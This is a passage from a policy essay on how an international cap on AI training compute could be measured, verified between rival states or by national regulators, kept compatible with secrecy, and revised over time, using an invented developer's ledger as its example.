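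The mixed rule combines 6.66 measured units with 5 units estimated by formula. If the estimate could be wrong by 30 percent (1.5 units) in either direction, the total lies between 10.16 and 13.16 units, or between 1.02 × 10^25 and 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP, and the project is illegal across the whole range. But the margin at the lower end is thin. If inspectors also missed 3 percent of the measured updates, the lowest possible total would be 9.96 units.

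The 30 percent margin is an assumption, and it is reasonable only if the authority controls the inputs. A developer would make a much larger error by counting only the fifth of the synthetic text that it kept, or by claiming half the real utilization. Either choice would make the project legal. The margin applies only to the two uncertain items. If it applied to the whole total, as in the European Union, the developer could report 9 units.

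If the range of possible totals crosses the cap, a rule can place the burden of uncertainty on the developer by allowing a project only when the top of its range is within the cap. A developer with 6.66 units of updates could then plan for about 2.6 units of rollouts and data generation instead of 3.34. This gives developers a reason to keep better records, which would narrow the range and recover some of the difference.

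The developer could also comply with the mixed rule honestly, by cutting data generation by 1.66 units. The student would still benefit from a teacher that took 36 units to train. Even so, the mixed rule is the best of the three for enforcing a cap. It counts the hidden work that developers can expand most easily, and whether a project complies doesn't depend on what they say about a model they trained years ago.

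### Rival states, national regulators and voluntary agreements

These recommendations suit an authority that can demand records and punish lies. An authority with weaker powers would be less able to confirm what a job was for or to find a record that contradicts a false entry, so it would need different treatments.

| Item | Rival states | National regulator | Companies pacing voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|
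| Pre-training and reinforcement-learning updates | Measure with equipment both sides trust | Measure, with audited logs | Outside evaluators check the logs |
| Rollouts and synthetic data | High default, lowered by proof | Formula with audited inputs | Declaration checked by evaluators |
| Purchased text | Ban | Compare the buyer's and seller's records | Ban by agreement |
| Discarded experiments | Leave out at first | Company-wide limit | Declare the total |

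A national regulator is best placed to use a broad definition, because the law can oblige developers, their suppliers and their staff to answer questions. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to slow frontier development today with essentially no further preparation. A regulator would still have to prescribe an allocation method before it could use company accounts like Anthropic's to dispute a compute declaration. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic pools its compute across all workloads and has not explained how it divides that pool between customers and development.

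Strong legal powers also create a risk of abuse, because officials who decide what each job was for could be harder on a company the government dislikes. AI Futures Project raises this concern about regulation based on risk assessments, and argues that a slowdown based on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally. That advantage shrinks as more of the ledger depends on officials' judgement of purpose, and a formula with published inputs preserves more of it.

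Declarations are less credible between rival states, because neither government can search the other's companies or prosecute their executives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of a possible agreement with China, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

Researchers are less pessimistic, though they disagree about timing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. These judgements may be compatible, since establishing how many chips a country has takes less evidence than establishing what those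 chips have computed. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, find that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a way to start sooner, called Whole-Lab Inspection. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside frontier companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. It suggests that inspectors could pick out the jobs that use the most compute and audit what they are for, to prevent AI systems from designing their successors unsupervised. The same method would probably find the invented developer's data generation, which takes 2.8 million chip-hours, unless the developer split it into many small jobs. Whole-Lab Inspection would show what a job is for better than any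 sensor could, but each government would have to let its rival's inspectors read its leading companies' internal messages.

Some critics think states shouldn't attempt such a count at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and says states compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. The objection is strong against rules that depend on purpose, because the same inference can serve a customer, serve an army or help train the next model. It is weaker against a count of large training runs, because they use compute in a way that inspectors can recognise.

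Rival states would do best to start with the items they can measure and use defaults for rollouts and synthetic data. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that indirect methods are hard to make robust against evasion, especially as algorithms become more efficient and developers spread training across more sites. MIRI therefore recommends early research on secure chips and trusted computing infrastructure.

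Companies that slow down voluntarily can open their records to outsiders without waiting for a law or treaty. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes Amodei's plan for independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination. Evaluators already embedded in a company could check a broad declaration with little extra work.

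Under a voluntary arrangement, nobody can fine a company for lying or stop it from leaving. Without a penalty, a company can expect to gain from a false entry unless it is certain to be caught or would lose customers, staff or investors if exposed. A voluntary total is therefore more useful as a shared measure of pace than as a strict limit. Companies could publish the full declared figure, with the evaluators' estimate of its error, and treat a sudden rise as a reason to ask questions.

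### Assurance and secrecy

Evidence of a job's purpose is often what developers and states most want to keep secret. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) argues that better verification may worsen this conflict. Additional assurance can expose something of strategic value, while attempts to limit that exposure leave doubt. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but also infer secrets from the same records. Domestic opponents of an agreement can then use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance, which exposes more secrets.

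Daley's precedent is the 1963 negotiation over a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so negotiators discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, proposed three a year, while the United States asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept rather than on seismology, knowing that inspections could also be used for espionage. A compute authority that required inspectors to confirm 95 percent of chip-hours, or accepted an error of 30 percent, would be making the same kind of political judgement.

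Daley draws on work by the arms-control scholars Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biological weapons. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A large cluster of AI chips has something in common with both, because it is a conspicuous industrial site that may serve research, customers, intelligence analysts and the military at once. Inspectors who check a training run there could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities support national security.

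In the ledger, pre-training is more like the silo, because a power meter outside the building can help detect it without recording any code or data. Synthetic data is more like the fermenter. To confirm the invented developer's 4 units, inspectors would need to examine the teacher model's logs and trace its text into the student's training data. Together, these reveal much of how the developer made the student. A broad definition therefore adds the items that require developers to disclose the most confidential information during checks.

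Supporters of privacy-preserving verification reply that inspectors can check confidential records without reading them. Harack and colleagues propose specialised verification hardware in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides have verified, much like the guarded cluster Baker and colleagues describe. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme for the pessimistic case in which military and intelligence agencies use the same chips for sensitive work. MIRI suggests evaluating AI models in a protected computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved. Such an environment could also be used to add up the entries in a ledger.

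Some of the information isn't very secret. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-level technical metrics it recommends publishing, so sharing them would be unlikely to shift the balance between the two countries. This argument applies to general facts about compute and capability, but not to one developer's training data.

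Daley accepts that new technology lets states verify more while intruding less, but he holds it to a demanding standard he calls *filterability*. Inspectors should be technically able to learn whether a state complied without learning its other secrets, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it conjecture that any system can meet this standard against a hostile state. Even a series of bare totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the totals until better AI can extract more from them.

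Privacy-preserving proofs are also only as useful as the claims they establish. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training". The invented teacher could satisfy that claim while writing 4 units of training text. For a broad definition, the developer would have to prove roughly that every piece of AI-generated text in the training data has a matching entry in the ledger. That requires trustworthy records from both the chips that generated the text and the chips that trained on it.

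A drafter can reduce the conflict without solving it. The shared data centre could report once per model, stating only whether the total is within the cap, instead of issuing regular figures for every item. A high default also lets a state keep its records secret if it accepts a smaller model. Doubt about the size of its hidden work then counts against that state, so its rivals have less reason to demand access. They would still argue over the size of the default and whether the state had undeclared chips.

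Daley's test case is milder than a cap. The United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors observe them, but they could keep developing more capable models. He thinks rivals might accept this arrangement if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that expected a lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to accept it, and presumably even less reason to accept a cap.

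### Changing the definition

Any definition will go out of date as developers find new ways to turn computation into capability. Casper and colleagues recommend that governments or standards bodies revise both thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect criteria based on a model's training compute to go out of date quickly, and think that even a regulator with the power to update them may find this difficult. A cap makes updating harder still, because each change can decide whether a company may build its next model.

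Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the director of the treaty's technical body proposes changes to definitions, and any member of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto them. If delay would create a security risk, the director can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. These emergency changes expire after 30 days unless the council approves them.

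The director can't use the emergency powers to change the definition of a training run. If developers began to classify rollouts as ordinary inference, the director could immediately lower the cap for everyone, but would have to use the normal procedure to make rollouts count. In 30 days of delay, 20,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the example's cap. A drafter could close this gap by adding the list of counted items to the emergency powers.

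The veto is harder to fix. A state whose companies benefit from a loophole could wait out the 30 days and then refuse to approve the change. The treaty could keep emergency changes in force until both states voted to end them, but neither is likely to give up its veto. Putting the accounting rules in a technical annex would help, because the states could then revise them without reopening the whole treaty. Scher and colleagues expect many details to go in such an annex, and compare this with nuclear inspections, whose details each country settled with the IAEA outside the main treaty.

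An authority also needs evidence to decide when to revise its rules. Under the same draft, it would monitor and evaluate models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, partly to see how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of compute. AI Futures Project suggests reserving perhaps 5 percent of a company's compute for published safety research at first, which would be tolerable even if all of it went into improving capabilities. The share could rise to 25 percent once the arrangement worked. An authority could likewise start with a small exemption for work that reduces risk and expand it later.

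Advance notice of a change gives honest developers time to prepare, but it also gives others time to avoid the new rule. AI Futures Project says one of the biggest weaknesses of a temporary pause is that companies could generate data beforehand and train on it later. If an authority announced in October that synthetic data would count from January, a developer could generate a year's supply before then. The authority could prevent this by counting synthetic data when a developer trains on it, regardless of when it was generated. Developers would then need records of work that didn't count when they did it. They should therefore have to declare items such as experiments even while the rule excludes those items from the total.

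A training run may also last longer than the interval between revisions, so a run that started legally could become illegal partway through. To avoid that, the authority could fix each run's accounting rule when it approves the run. It would still need a way to stop a dangerous run, and the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body pause training if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

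Finished models are harder to deal with. If the authority replaced a count of measured updates with the mixed rule, the invented model's total would rise from 6.66 to 11.66 units, making a legal model illegal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, and the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. A navy can prove that it has broken up a ship, but a developer can't recall every copy of a model it has published.

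The lower ceiling that Scher and colleagues set for further training of older models could also apply after each revision. If that ceiling were a tenth of the cap, the hypothetical developer could keep selling its model but could add no more than 1 unit of training. If the authority also bans learning from models above the cap, it has to decide which of the two totals applies to the old model. The new total of 11.66 is above the cap, so applying it would prevent the developer from using the old model as a teacher to pass its advantage on to later models.
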